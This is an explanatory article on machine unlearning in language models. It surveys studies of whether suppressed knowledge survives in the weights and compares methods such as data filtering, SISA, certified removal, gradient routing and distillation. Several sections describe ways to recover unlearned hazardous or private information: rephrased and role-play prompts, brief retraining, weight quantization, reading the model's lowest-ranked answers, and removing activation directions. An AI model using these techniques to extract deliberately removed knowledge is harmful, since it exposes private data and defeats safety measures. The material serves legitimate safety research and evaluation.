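Repairing a model with parts of the original could put the knowledge back rather than uncover it. Shone and Dunlap took some of the neurons that unlearning had changed and returned them to their earlier state. 凤凰网 reports that they restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons, and that in some models some of the suppressed answers then ranked first again. According to Infobae, restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on which neurons were restored.

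The restored neurons came from a model that could answer the questions, so they could have contained a few of the facts themselves. The neurons for individual people described earlier show that a single neuron can matter a great deal to one subject. But a few dozen neurons seem unlikely to supply the answers to a broad set of questions.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain away because it added nothing to the model. Under two methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in one overall direction. When the researchers removed only that direction, the right answer ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%, according to 凤凰网. They removed the same direction for every question, so the removal could not have supplied the right answers.

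### Evidence that some knowledge is gone

In nine of the 23 models, the right answer did not stay in first place on most questions. This is evidence of a deeper change, but it falls well short of proving erasure. The K-FADE and CUT models started below one half in the experiment just described. If that experiment used the same questions as the main count, these models were among the nine, and removing one direction made their knowledge visible again. It is less clear what happened inside the others, because noise strong enough to scramble the ranking would give the same result as a missing fact.

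The 2024 repair of Zephyr-7B was also incomplete. After the researchers removed the shift, more than half of the loss on cybersecurity remained, and some answers were fluent but differed from the original model's. The researchers suggested that RMU had turned neurons that once helped with hazardous questions into sources of noise, so their earlier contribution was gone, but their tests of this were inconclusive. The repair may also have done some harm. In the example with two numbers, removing the second direction turns (2, 101) into (2, 0), which deletes the original 1 along with the noise. An incomplete recovery therefore sets a lower limit on what the model still holds, but can't establish that the rest has been erased.

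Researchers can draw a firmer conclusion from small networks whose weights they can read directly. Kodama and colleagues found that gradient ascent barely changed the encoding of the unwanted clause in these networks. They also tried a "task vector", a method in which a developer trains a copy of the network further on the unwanted concept, records how its weights change and subtracts that change from the original weights. This too left the encoding almost intact, at an average distance of no more than 0.017 from the original, where 1 would mean unrelated weights.

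The missing clause was much harder to restore in the new networks that had learned to imitate the original on the other clauses. Kodama and colleagues could not restore it even with further training on all the clauses together, although training on that clause alone taught it to the networks. So a procedure that builds a replacement network, instead of adjusting the old one, can produce a network that lacks the fact. Because these networks are so small, they are good evidence that this is possible but weak evidence that it happens in a language model.

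### When a trace is not knowledge

Some traces would exist even if the model had never seen the forget set. In February 2026, researchers tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activations into simpler features, to find the features that mark a forgotten category. When they strengthened those features while the network ran, it often recognised the category again with most of the methods. This suggests that unlearning had changed the final decision but left the features intact.

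But the same test also restored the category in networks given the strictest treatment, retraining without the deleted pictures. The retraining had started from a network already trained to recognise many kinds of objects, and its general features were enough to recover the category. A network never trained on labelled pictures of a particular dog breed may still represent fur, ears and snouts well enough to identify the breed with a little help. The test therefore can't distinguish memory of the deleted pictures from general skill unless the investigator also has a network retrained from scratch for comparison.

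The same difficulty arises with language models, because a probe that recovers the right answer from an unlearned model may be relying partly on related knowledge that the developer meant to keep. This is a serious problem for WMDP, whose questions are deliberately close to ordinary biology and computing. It matters less for TOFU, where the facts are invented and a reference model takes little compute to train. An investigator can train the same probe on the reference model and subtract what it recovers there.

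The objection that unusable facts are hardly knowledge also applies to these traces, because a network may carry information that no later computation uses. Infobae points out that Shone and Dunlap did not measure whether their 14 models could help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Producing one correct fact is much easier than planning an attack.

Experiments that intervene in a model overcome part of this objection. When removing a direction changes which answer ranks first, the remaining network must have used the stored information to rank it. Other work tests models only by asking them questions. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which changed wording and strategic prompts exposed gaps that standard tests had missed.

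How much a trace matters also depends on what the developer wanted to remove. A model that can only rank four written answers is little help to someone planning an attack, because somebody else has to write the right answer first. The same ability is more dangerous to Alice, because a stranger who already suspects that she lives on one of four streets could use the ranking to find out which.

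## How much unlearned knowledge comes back, and what does its return prove?

Suppose a developer makes a model forget Alice's address. A tester then briefly trains the model on a page that contains the address, and the model gives it again. This proves nothing about the unlearning, because a model that had never known the address could have learned it from that page. Most recovery experiments are less crude but have the same problem. A fact that comes back may have stayed in the weights, or the tester's intervention may have supplied it. The model may also have guessed it or worked it out from facts the developer meant to keep.

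### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, dealt with this by randomly splitting the facts a model should have forgotten, retraining the model on one part and testing it on the rest. If the facts are independent, retraining on one part gives the model no information about the rest, so correct answers must come from what the weights already held. Zheng and colleagues used the same logic in their study of accidental forgetting.

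Retraining a model on some unlearned facts can bring back others because unlearning often hides many facts with one shared change, such as a shift in activations on a whole topic. Training on any of those facts pushes the model to undo that change, which uncovers the rest.

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method has truly removed that year, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from random variation in training, as they would have been if the right answer were 1949. In their notation, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer, Y, has to be zero:

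I(U(θ), Y) = 0

In the earlier two-fact memory, System B meets this standard and System A does not.

The main experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion weights and four sets of multiple-choice questions. One set asked for the years of 20th-century events, one came from MMLU, a general exam-style test, and one contained WMDP questions with overlapping facts filtered out. The fourth asked for the birth years of randomly named people, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. For each set, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others, then repeated this with a different split. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

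Deeb and Roger measure recovery by dividing the retrained model's accuracy on the tested facts by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from the model's original training, this ratio was at least 88% for every method. The ratio includes lucky guesses, so it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 80%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%. Guessing among four choices gives 25%, and subtracting that from both scores leaves 45.4 points out of 55, which is still a recovery of 83%. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining restored much of the model's knowledge of the years.

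For the invented birthdays, recovery was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger also retrained a copy of Llama that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score on the tested ones was 31.2%. If the original model remembered nearly all of them, a model that knew none would have a recovery ratio of a little over 31%, so the other two methods came close to that level. The researchers suspect that knowledge added in a late round of fine-tuning is superficial and easier to reverse. TOFU and many studies of private data rely on such knowledge, so they may make unlearning look more effective than it is on facts a model learned in its original training.

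The forgotten birthdays did come back in an earlier version of the birthday set, which contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger noticed the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them, and removing them reversed the finding for two of the three methods.

The never-trained control was possible only for the birthdays, since nobody has a copy of Llama 3 trained without text about the 20th century. It is also harder to guarantee that real facts are independent of one another. One question is when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as the options. A model that had lost this date could still infer it if it retained the fact that the king succeeded Franco, who died in 1975. Such inference may account for some of the 88%, but it is unlikely to explain most of it across three such different sets of questions.

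Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test can detect knowledge that is certainly there. They taught Llama the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers until it reached 98% accuracy. They then trained only the second half to make it unlearn some of the birthdays, which left the layers first trained on them unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the ones to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other unlearned ones to 83%.

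The test could still miss facts that an unlearning method had hidden separately in different parts of the model, because uncovering one would not uncover the others. A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that information survived, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it was erased.

### Faster relearning

Psychologists have another way to detect a remaining trace, which works even if the test supplies the forgotten material. In 1885, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described how he had memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed himself as he learned the same lists again. He called the share of the original time that he no longer needed "savings":

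savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

Ebbinghaus relearned lists in about a third less time than they had first taken him after a gap of a day, and in about a fifth less after a month. This saving is a more sensitive measure of memory than recall, because a person can show it on a list she cannot recite at all.

Ebbinghaus measured his first learning time, but nobody knows how long a language model took to learn Alice's address, because it was learning from millions of other pages during the same training. The natural substitute is the time a retrained reference model needs to learn the address for the first time. If that model needs 200 training steps and the unlearned model needs 50, the savings are 75%. If both need 50, the savings are zero, and the fast relearning is not evidence of a trace.

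Relearning tests often omit a comparison with a model that never learned the information. Deeb and Roger object that without a reliable baseline, the number of relearning steps cannot show whether a method removed information or hid it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* comes close to providing a baseline for hazardous knowledge. It filtered this knowledge out of its models' original training data, then fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of biology papers that experts had labelled as risky. The results indicate how much a model can learn afresh.

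Slow relearning can also mislead, because some methods make further training harder without removing any knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested one called RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text. They fine-tuned the RepNoise model and, after a wide search for suitable training settings, reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model.

A tester can avoid much of the problem by retraining on material unrelated to the forgotten facts. Łucki and colleagues reported in 2024 that brief training on a handful of unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge in a model treated with RMU. Such examples cannot teach a model the answers to biology questions, so those answers must have survived the unlearning.

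Some forgetting survives retraining, however. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) divides unlearning into two phases. In the first, the model's error on material it should keep has risen by less than 0.1%, and in the second it has risen by more. Further training usually reversed the forgetting from the second phase but not from the first. One plausible explanation is that much of the knowledge that returns had been lost only because unlearning damaged the model's general ability to answer, which a little training of almost any kind repaired. Deeb and Roger allowed accuracy to fall by up to 5%. That is a different measure, but it probably permits far more disruption than a 0.1% rise in error, so many of their models may have been well into the second phase.

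### Changing the question

Retraining requires access to the weights, but someone who uses a model through a website can change only the question. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, the study that Microsoft Research summarised in the post mentioned earlier, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how much information changing the question recovers. They fine-tuned the three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on all 200 TOFU authors, then made it forget two of them with each of four methods: NPO, its simplified form, RMU and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers.

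On TOFU's standard measure of forgetting, a score near 1 means that a model behaves much like a reference model that never learned about the authors. RMU scored 0.765 and the others between 0.919 and 0.999. Gupta and colleagues then had a second language model rephrase the 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles, including role play, appeals to authority and hypothetical scenarios, and revise any attempt that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed. The researchers counted scores above 0.2 as successful recoveries.

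By this count, the questions recovered information in 72.8% of cases after NPO and 84.3% after RMU, with the other two methods in between. The rate for what the paper calls the "unprotected base model" was 87.5%, so these rates, taken at face value, mean that unlearning protected very little.

The plainest of the eight styles, which just asked the question and requested a full factual answer, succeeded 77.5–82.5% of the time, so clever phrasing explains less of this than one might expect. Either the unlearned models still answered ordinary questions correctly despite their high scores for forgetting, or the scoring counted many wrong answers as recoveries.

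The scoring is unreliable in places. One of the researchers judged ten replies without seeing their scores and agreed with the automatic scoring on seven. Two of the other three were made-up answers that the scoring had accepted. In TOFU, for instance, one author's father is a florist and his mother a game developer. The model called them an architect and a journalist, and its reply scored 0.739. The third was a correct answer that scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Ten deliberately varied replies are too few to establish how often such errors occur.

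Putting the same questions to a model that had never learned about the authors would show how many of the apparent recoveries are guesses or scoring errors. Gupta and colleagues report no such control for their recovery rates, even though TOFU's standard measure depends on a reference model of this kind. The 87.5% figure cannot replace this control because the paper does not make clear which model it comes from. It was presumably the model that had learned about all the authors and had not yet forgotten any, but if it was a Llama model that had never read about them, 87.5% would be the rate of false alarms.

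The study's main example could have been a guess. After unlearning with simplified NPO, the model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an invented author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone could guess from his surname. Other replies are much harder to explain as guesses. When asked how the professions of Nikolai Abilov's parents had influenced his writing, the same model reproduced a 27-word sentence from the forgotten data exactly, which no model would do by chance. The weak correlations between different methods' scores, at 0.29 or less, are also some evidence against guessing as a general explanation, because easily guessed answers should have leaked under all four methods. However, a noisy scoring model could also have weakened those correlations. The study shows that some of the information survived, but its percentages are a poor measure of how much.

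Gupta and colleagues also put the plain questions in seven other languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. They note that this result is not directly comparable with the English ones because they used a different measure, which counted a reply if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. A correct reply in Hindi shares almost no words with an answer in English, so the measure would miss it unless one was translated first. The leak rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, roughly the pattern this problem would produce. The low average is therefore weak evidence that the models had forgotten the authors in other languages.

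### Restricting the form of the answer

A postcode tests whether knowledge has returned more clearly than a biography does, because it has one right answer that is hard to guess. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, on these details, then used five unlearning methods to try to remove a few of them.

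After gradient ascent, the models typically answered questions about forgotten details with nonsense, such as one digit repeated many times. Hu and colleagues then considered only characters that fit the format of the missing detail and checked how the models ranked them. The right characters often ranked last, like "Elm" in the earlier street example. After a form of gradient ascent that also penalises changes to other answers, the lowest-ranked characters matched about 97% of the characters in the forgotten postcodes.

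That figure comes from 20 questions, with four phrasings for each of five people. The answers contain 120 characters, so at 97%, about four were wrong. Picking letters and digits at random would get about 7% right. With only five people, the exact percentage is uncertain, but chance is not a credible explanation.

Hu and colleagues also ran the control that the study of changed questions lacks. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B on everything except the details to be forgotten and examined its rankings in the same way. The fine-tuning did not improve its answers for postcodes or social insurance numbers, and the small changes on the other details were consistent with chance. The answers therefore had not come from the format or the method of reading the rankings.

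Another method, preference optimization, trains a model to answer unwanted questions with phrases such as "I don't know". After this training, the right characters were usually still near the top of the ranking, and only the refusal hid them. The table gives the average error in the models' ordinary answers and in their highest-ranked answers of the right form. An error of 0 means a perfect answer, and for birth years an error of 1 means a miss of 20 years or more.

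| Forgotten detail | DeepSeek-7B, ordinary | DeepSeek-7B, restricted | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

NPO was more resistant to recovery. Restricting the form of the answer barely reduced its errors, so the researchers generated lists of the model's most likely postcodes. The best entry on a list of ten or more was closer to the truth than the best of equally many random guesses, which suggests that some information remained. But the researchers needed the true postcode to identify the best entry, so an attacker with the same list would not know which one to pick.

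### Rounding the weights

Developers often shrink a finished model by storing each weight less precisely, a process called quantization. With four bits per weight, for instance, each stored number can take only 16 values. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that quantization can undo unlearning. At full precision, models treated with unlearning methods designed to keep them useful retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After rounding to four bits, they retained 83%.

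They attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.53. Both numbers round to 0.5, so rounding undoes the change. But if a weight moves from 0.54 to 0.56, the first number rounds to 0.5 and the second to 0.6, so rounding enlarges the change from 0.02 to 0.1. Whether rounding reverses the unlearning therefore depends on how many weights round to a different value after unlearning, and on what those weights do.

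Rounding is a good test because it uses no text or questions, so it cannot teach the model anything about the forgotten facts. Someone who compresses a public model this way to run it on a laptop could also bring back the forgotten material by accident.

Later results are mixed. A course project, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, reproduced the finding on another benchmark and another family of models, and found the same effect with pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. This was its author's first AI safety research project, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that the effect is not confined to one benchmark.

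Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that rounding alone recovered little of their private data. For gradient ascent with the added penalty, the error stayed at 0.85 for birth years and 1.00 for social insurance numbers when they reduced the weights to four bits. Rounding also made their more successful method, which used the lowest-ranked digits, less accurate. Its error for social insurance numbers rose from 0.11 at full precision to 0.80 at four bits. One possible reason is that unlearning made dozens of passes through the forget set, which may have moved the weights too far for rounding to move them back. A developer who tested only for recovery after rounding could wrongly conclude that these models had forgotten the numbers.

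### Did the test supply the answer?

Feng and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing evaluations of unlearning are inconclusive, partly because many tests add new information to the model and may reteach the knowledge they are meant to recover. They also found that results vary greatly across tasks. They recommend that testers add as little information to the model as possible.

Their objection is most serious when a tester retrains a model on the forgotten text itself. It is weaker when she retrains on other facts, because these supply only the topic and the format of the questions. The case of Shone and Dunlap's restored neurons, discussed earlier, is harder to judge. Inc. Russia adds that their study recovered only part of the lost knowledge and does not prove that complete removal is impossible.

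One can sometimes calculate the most information a test could have supplied. A postcode of three letters and three digits has 26³ × 10³, or about 17.6 million, possible values, so identifying one takes about 24 bits. Hu and colleagues had to decide whether to read a model's ranking from the top or from the bottom. If they made that choice once for a whole set of postcodes, it added one bit, which is far too little to specify one postcode, let alone five.

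For most tests no such calculation is possible, and the best way to measure what the test itself contributes is to run it on a reference model retrained without the forget set. Suppose an unlearned model's score on four-choice questions about the forget set rises from 30% to 75% after brief retraining, a gain of 45 points. Suppose also that the same retraining raises the reference model's score from 35% to 42%. Of those 42 points, 25 come from guessing, ten from inference and seven from the brief retraining. The unlearned model scored 33 points higher, and that difference is the evidence that it had kept something.

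The reference model has to go through the same intervention as the unlearned one, because each kind of test can mislead in its own way. When the questions are changed, the reference model would show how often a model can guess from his name that a man called Al-Kuwaiti comes from Kuwait. In a relearning test, it shows how long the material takes to learn the first time, which is needed to calculate the savings in relearning. Rounding the weights also requires the comparison, because a rounded model can still answer some questions from general knowledge.

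The subtraction is only approximate. If unlearning damaged a model so badly that it learns more slowly than the reference model, the difference between them understates what it kept. The larger problem is that a reference model for facts from a model's original training is expensive to produce, so researchers often use invented facts instead. But Deeb and Roger's results with birthdays suggest that facts added after the original training can be unusually easy to remove. The experiments with the best controls may therefore provide the least evidence about knowledge from a model's original training.

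## Which methods do keep information out of the weights?

The surest way to get Alice's page out of a model is to delete the page from the training data, train a new model from scratch and destroy the old one. Questioning or retraining the new model cannot uncover any trace of the page, because its weights never depended on it. However, training a new model takes a lot of computation. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* models are small by current standards, with 6.9 billion weights, yet each one processed 550 billion tokens in training. At the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, that is about 2.3 × 10²² operations, and the next deletion request would require as many again.

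### Retraining only a part

A developer who expects deletion requests can arrange the training so that each request affects only part of the system. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated". The developer splits the training data into shards, with each item in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each shard in isolation. To answer a question, the system puts it to every model and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. If Alice's page is in the seventh shard, only the seventh model learned from it, so the developer retrains only that model.

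Slicing reduces the work further. Each model trains on its shard in stages, adding one slice of data at each stage, and the developer saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice. If Alice's page is in the last of ten slices, the developer can restart from the copy saved just before that slice. The developer also has to delete all copies saved after the model trained on her page, because they still carry its influence.

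With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data, but this advantage shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. The probability that a given shard is unaffected is 0.95 after one random deletion and 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, after 20. Twenty requests therefore affect about 64% of the shards on average, and 100 requests affect more than 99%. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this as one of SISA's main limitations. According to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), it helps to know in advance which data people are likely to want deleted. A developer could, for example, put that data in the same few shards.

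SISA guarantees exact removal for almost any kind of model, but *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee covers only requests that don't depend on the published model. If people ask for deletion because the model repeated their details, what the old model memorised affects whose data remains to train the new one. The paper also describes a variant that keeps a guarantee in this case, provided the developer chooses the shards independently of one another.

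SISA is poorly suited to language models. Each of the 20 models learns from only a twentieth of the text, which makes it weaker, and the system has to run all 20 for every answer. Alice's address may also be on several web pages in different shards, and SISA removes only the copies that the developer finds.

### A mathematical guarantee

Another approach is to change the trained model directly and prove that the result is as good as retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined what such a proof has to establish. Let D be the training data and x the item to remove. A is the training procedure, which involves some randomness, so the same data can produce different models. M is the removal procedure, which receives the trained model, the data and x. T is any set of models one cares to name, such as all those that complete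 "Alice lives at" with her real address. Removal is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every D, x and T:

P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ

P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) + δ

D∖x is the data without x, so A(D∖x) is the retrained model. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, something that retrained models do 10% of the time must happen between 9% and 11.1% of the time after removal. Retraining achieves ε = 0.

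The first line rules out any behavior that is much more common after removal than after retraining, such as giving Alice's address or always ranking it last. The second rules out any behavior that is much less common after removal. For example, if retrained models sometimes named her street by chance but unlearned models never did, an observer who saw the name would know the model had been retrained.

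The definition compares probabilities rather than weights because a model with weights very close to those of the retrained one can still reveal a deleted item. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model in which each training item controls one weight, which is exactly zero if the item was never in the training data. If a removal procedure left that weight at 0.001, the model would be very close to the retrained one, but anyone who read the weight could tell that the item had been in the data.

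They also gave a procedure that meets the definition for linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of their inputs:

w⁻ = w\* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w\* is the trained weights, Δ is the removed item's contribution to the slope of the loss for each weight, and H records how each weight's slope changes when another weight changes. This single step gives weights close to those that retraining would have produced. The small remaining error could still reveal something about x, so the developer hides it by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. The worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so the guarantee weakens with each one.

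The definition can apply to large language models, but the proof does not cover them. It requires a convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and training that reaches it. A language model's loss is not convex, and where training ends depends on the order of the data and on chance. Nobody can therefore calculate how far the step lands from the weights that retraining without the deleted data would produce, or how much noise would hide the error. The size of H is another obstacle. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, H would have nearly 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and inverting it by the usual method would take on the order of 10²⁹ operations, millions of times more than training the model again.

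A developer could instead add enough noise throughout training that no single item changes the finished model much, a property called differential privacy. A model trained this way meets the definition without a removal step. But Guo and colleagues note that most such models lose a lot of accuracy, even when the guarantee is weak.

### Leaving the data out

If a developer knows before training what a model should not learn, they can leave it out of the training data instead of removing it later. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a small classifier to score every training document for harmfulness and left out those above a threshold. They then trained one model on the filtered data and another on the same number of unfiltered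 documents.

Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, it removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, the 33% reduction that the researchers report. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Two-thirds of the measurable knowledge remained, presumably because the classifier missed some documents or the model could work out answers from the ordinary science it was supposed to learn.

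Choosing what to filter was difficult. A large language model with written instructions was the best classifier on the researchers' artificial test documents, but when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues also left open how much of the lost knowledge further training would restore.

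EleutherAI tested this with a cruder and more aggressive filter. A language model listed key terms from documents on biological threats, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The strictest version dropped all flagged documents, more than 8% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

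The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of the further training mentioned earlier, which used 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times the limit for models with safeguards added after training, and earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. A few hundred steps are enough to uncover hidden knowledge but apparently too few to teach it, so the filtered models' resistance is some of the best evidence that the knowledge was absent from their weights.

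Models trained on filtered data can still get the missing information from their input. EleutherAI found that such models could use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. In the same way, a model that never trained on Alice's page will give out her address if the assistant fetches the page. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text helped, but none of the defences EleutherAI tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

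### Giving the knowledge a removable place

Filtering produces a single model that lacks the filtered knowledge for every user, but a developer may want to give vetted virologists a model that knows virology. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model on all the data but controls which weights each text can change. If virology text mainly changes a reserved set of weights, deleting that set should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology. The LACUNA experiment described earlier used a similar restriction to plant facts in known places.

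Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea into selective gradient masking and used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with a filter that dropped only biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. Masking gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping everything else than either filter did. It also removed more biology than filtering when some labels were wrong. Unlabeled biology articles still mostly changed the reserved weights, perhaps because those weights already predicted such text best and so received most of the correction.

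The largest test so far is GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward layer. The layer's output is then

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the general part, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if not. The general part is always on. When the model reads virology, the virology module is on too and always learns, while the general weights learn only some of the time. When it reads ordinary text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes on, so that the general part learns to work with or without one.

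Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject by finding how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means the end of training and 0.5 means halfway. Their first test used two million children's stories and models with 26 million weights. Four of the stories' 48 topics had their own modules. The table compares GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to give every possible token equal probability when it reads unwanted text.

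| Method | Topics to keep | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had not been trained on, because a story about aliens uses much the same language as any other story. With GRAM, performance on the forgotten topics recovered no further than it did in the filtered models, while with MaxEnt it recovered almost completely.

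The researchers then trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again nearly matched filtering, with a fifth of the training needed for the five filtered models it replaced. This is somewhat surprising, because the general weights had learned from about half of the specialist text. The retraining test was much milder than EleutherAI's, with about half a million tokens per subject instead of 300 million, so it doesn't show that GRAM would resist a determined attacker equally well.

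GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed half of the labels. It scored 0.60 on the forgotten subjects, while filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better), because the whole model learns from any virology paper that the filter misses. GRAM trains on unlabelled text with every module switched on, and the virology module seems to absorb much of the virology. However, the researchers removed the labels at random. Real classifiers probably miss particular kinds of document repeatedly, and a module might not absorb a kind of text that was never labelled in training.

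Across seven sizes from 50 million to five billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. As the models grew, they fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the forgotten subjects, though Roland and colleagues caution in their summary that larger models still did better on those subjects than smaller ones. Each of the two largest sizes had only one training run. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a task, and nobody yet knows how well the separation holds up after a model is trained to follow instructions. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

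Whether GRAM erases anything depends on what the developer does with the module. If the developer keeps it on its servers and switches it off for most users, the knowledge is only suppressed for them, like the address behind System A's filter. If the developer deletes the module from a copy before releasing it, people who download that copy get only whatever part of the knowledge reached the general weights.

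The method also requires the developer to name the subjects in advance, and it has been tested on at most 20 story topics. Building a module for every person who might ask for deletion is hardly practical. Roland and colleagues mention a concurrent method, from Ghosal and colleagues, that confines many individual facts to removable weights, but it has been tested at only one model size.

### Rebuilding a network from its answers

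Most developers already have a trained model and no modules to delete. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied how much the starting weights matter in that case. They trained one model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages until the two models' predictions were almost identical. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model in the same way.

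The three models gave almost indistinguishable answers. But when the researchers trained them all on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The model that had started from random weights learned about as slowly as the one that had never seen Korean. Perfectly imitating a retrained model had therefore left the old knowledge in place, and only starting from random weights had removed it. Kodama and colleagues found the same contrast in their much smaller networks.

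Distillation trains one network to imitate another, and developers often use it to make small, cheap copies of large models. Lee and colleagues applied standard unlearning methods to a model and then distilled it into a new, untrained network. The copies relearned the unwanted skills much more slowly than the unlearned originals, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A copy learns only from the original's outputs, so knowledge that remains in the original but no longer appears in its outputs tends not to transfer.

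How resistant a distilled copy is depends on how well the original model was unlearned. In one test, models were meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. A model treated with RMU still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. A MaxEnt model scored 1.3% and 80%, and its distilled copy was more resistant than the RMU model's. Distillation could also pass on the clues that suppression leaves behind. If the original always ranks "Elm" last among possible streets for Alice, a copy trained on questions about her would learn to do the same.

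Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried a partial reset:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Each weight θ of the unlearned model shrinks by a fraction α and receives random noise N, scaled by α × β. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 that drew noise of 0.2 would become 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. The damaged network then learns to imitate the unlearned model until it has recovered at least 95% of the skills to be kept. A larger α made relearning slower but required more repair. At the strongest settings, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data. The reduced labeling may matter more than the saved computation, since sorting all the training data is often impossible, and each deletion request would still take most of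 the computation needed for retraining.

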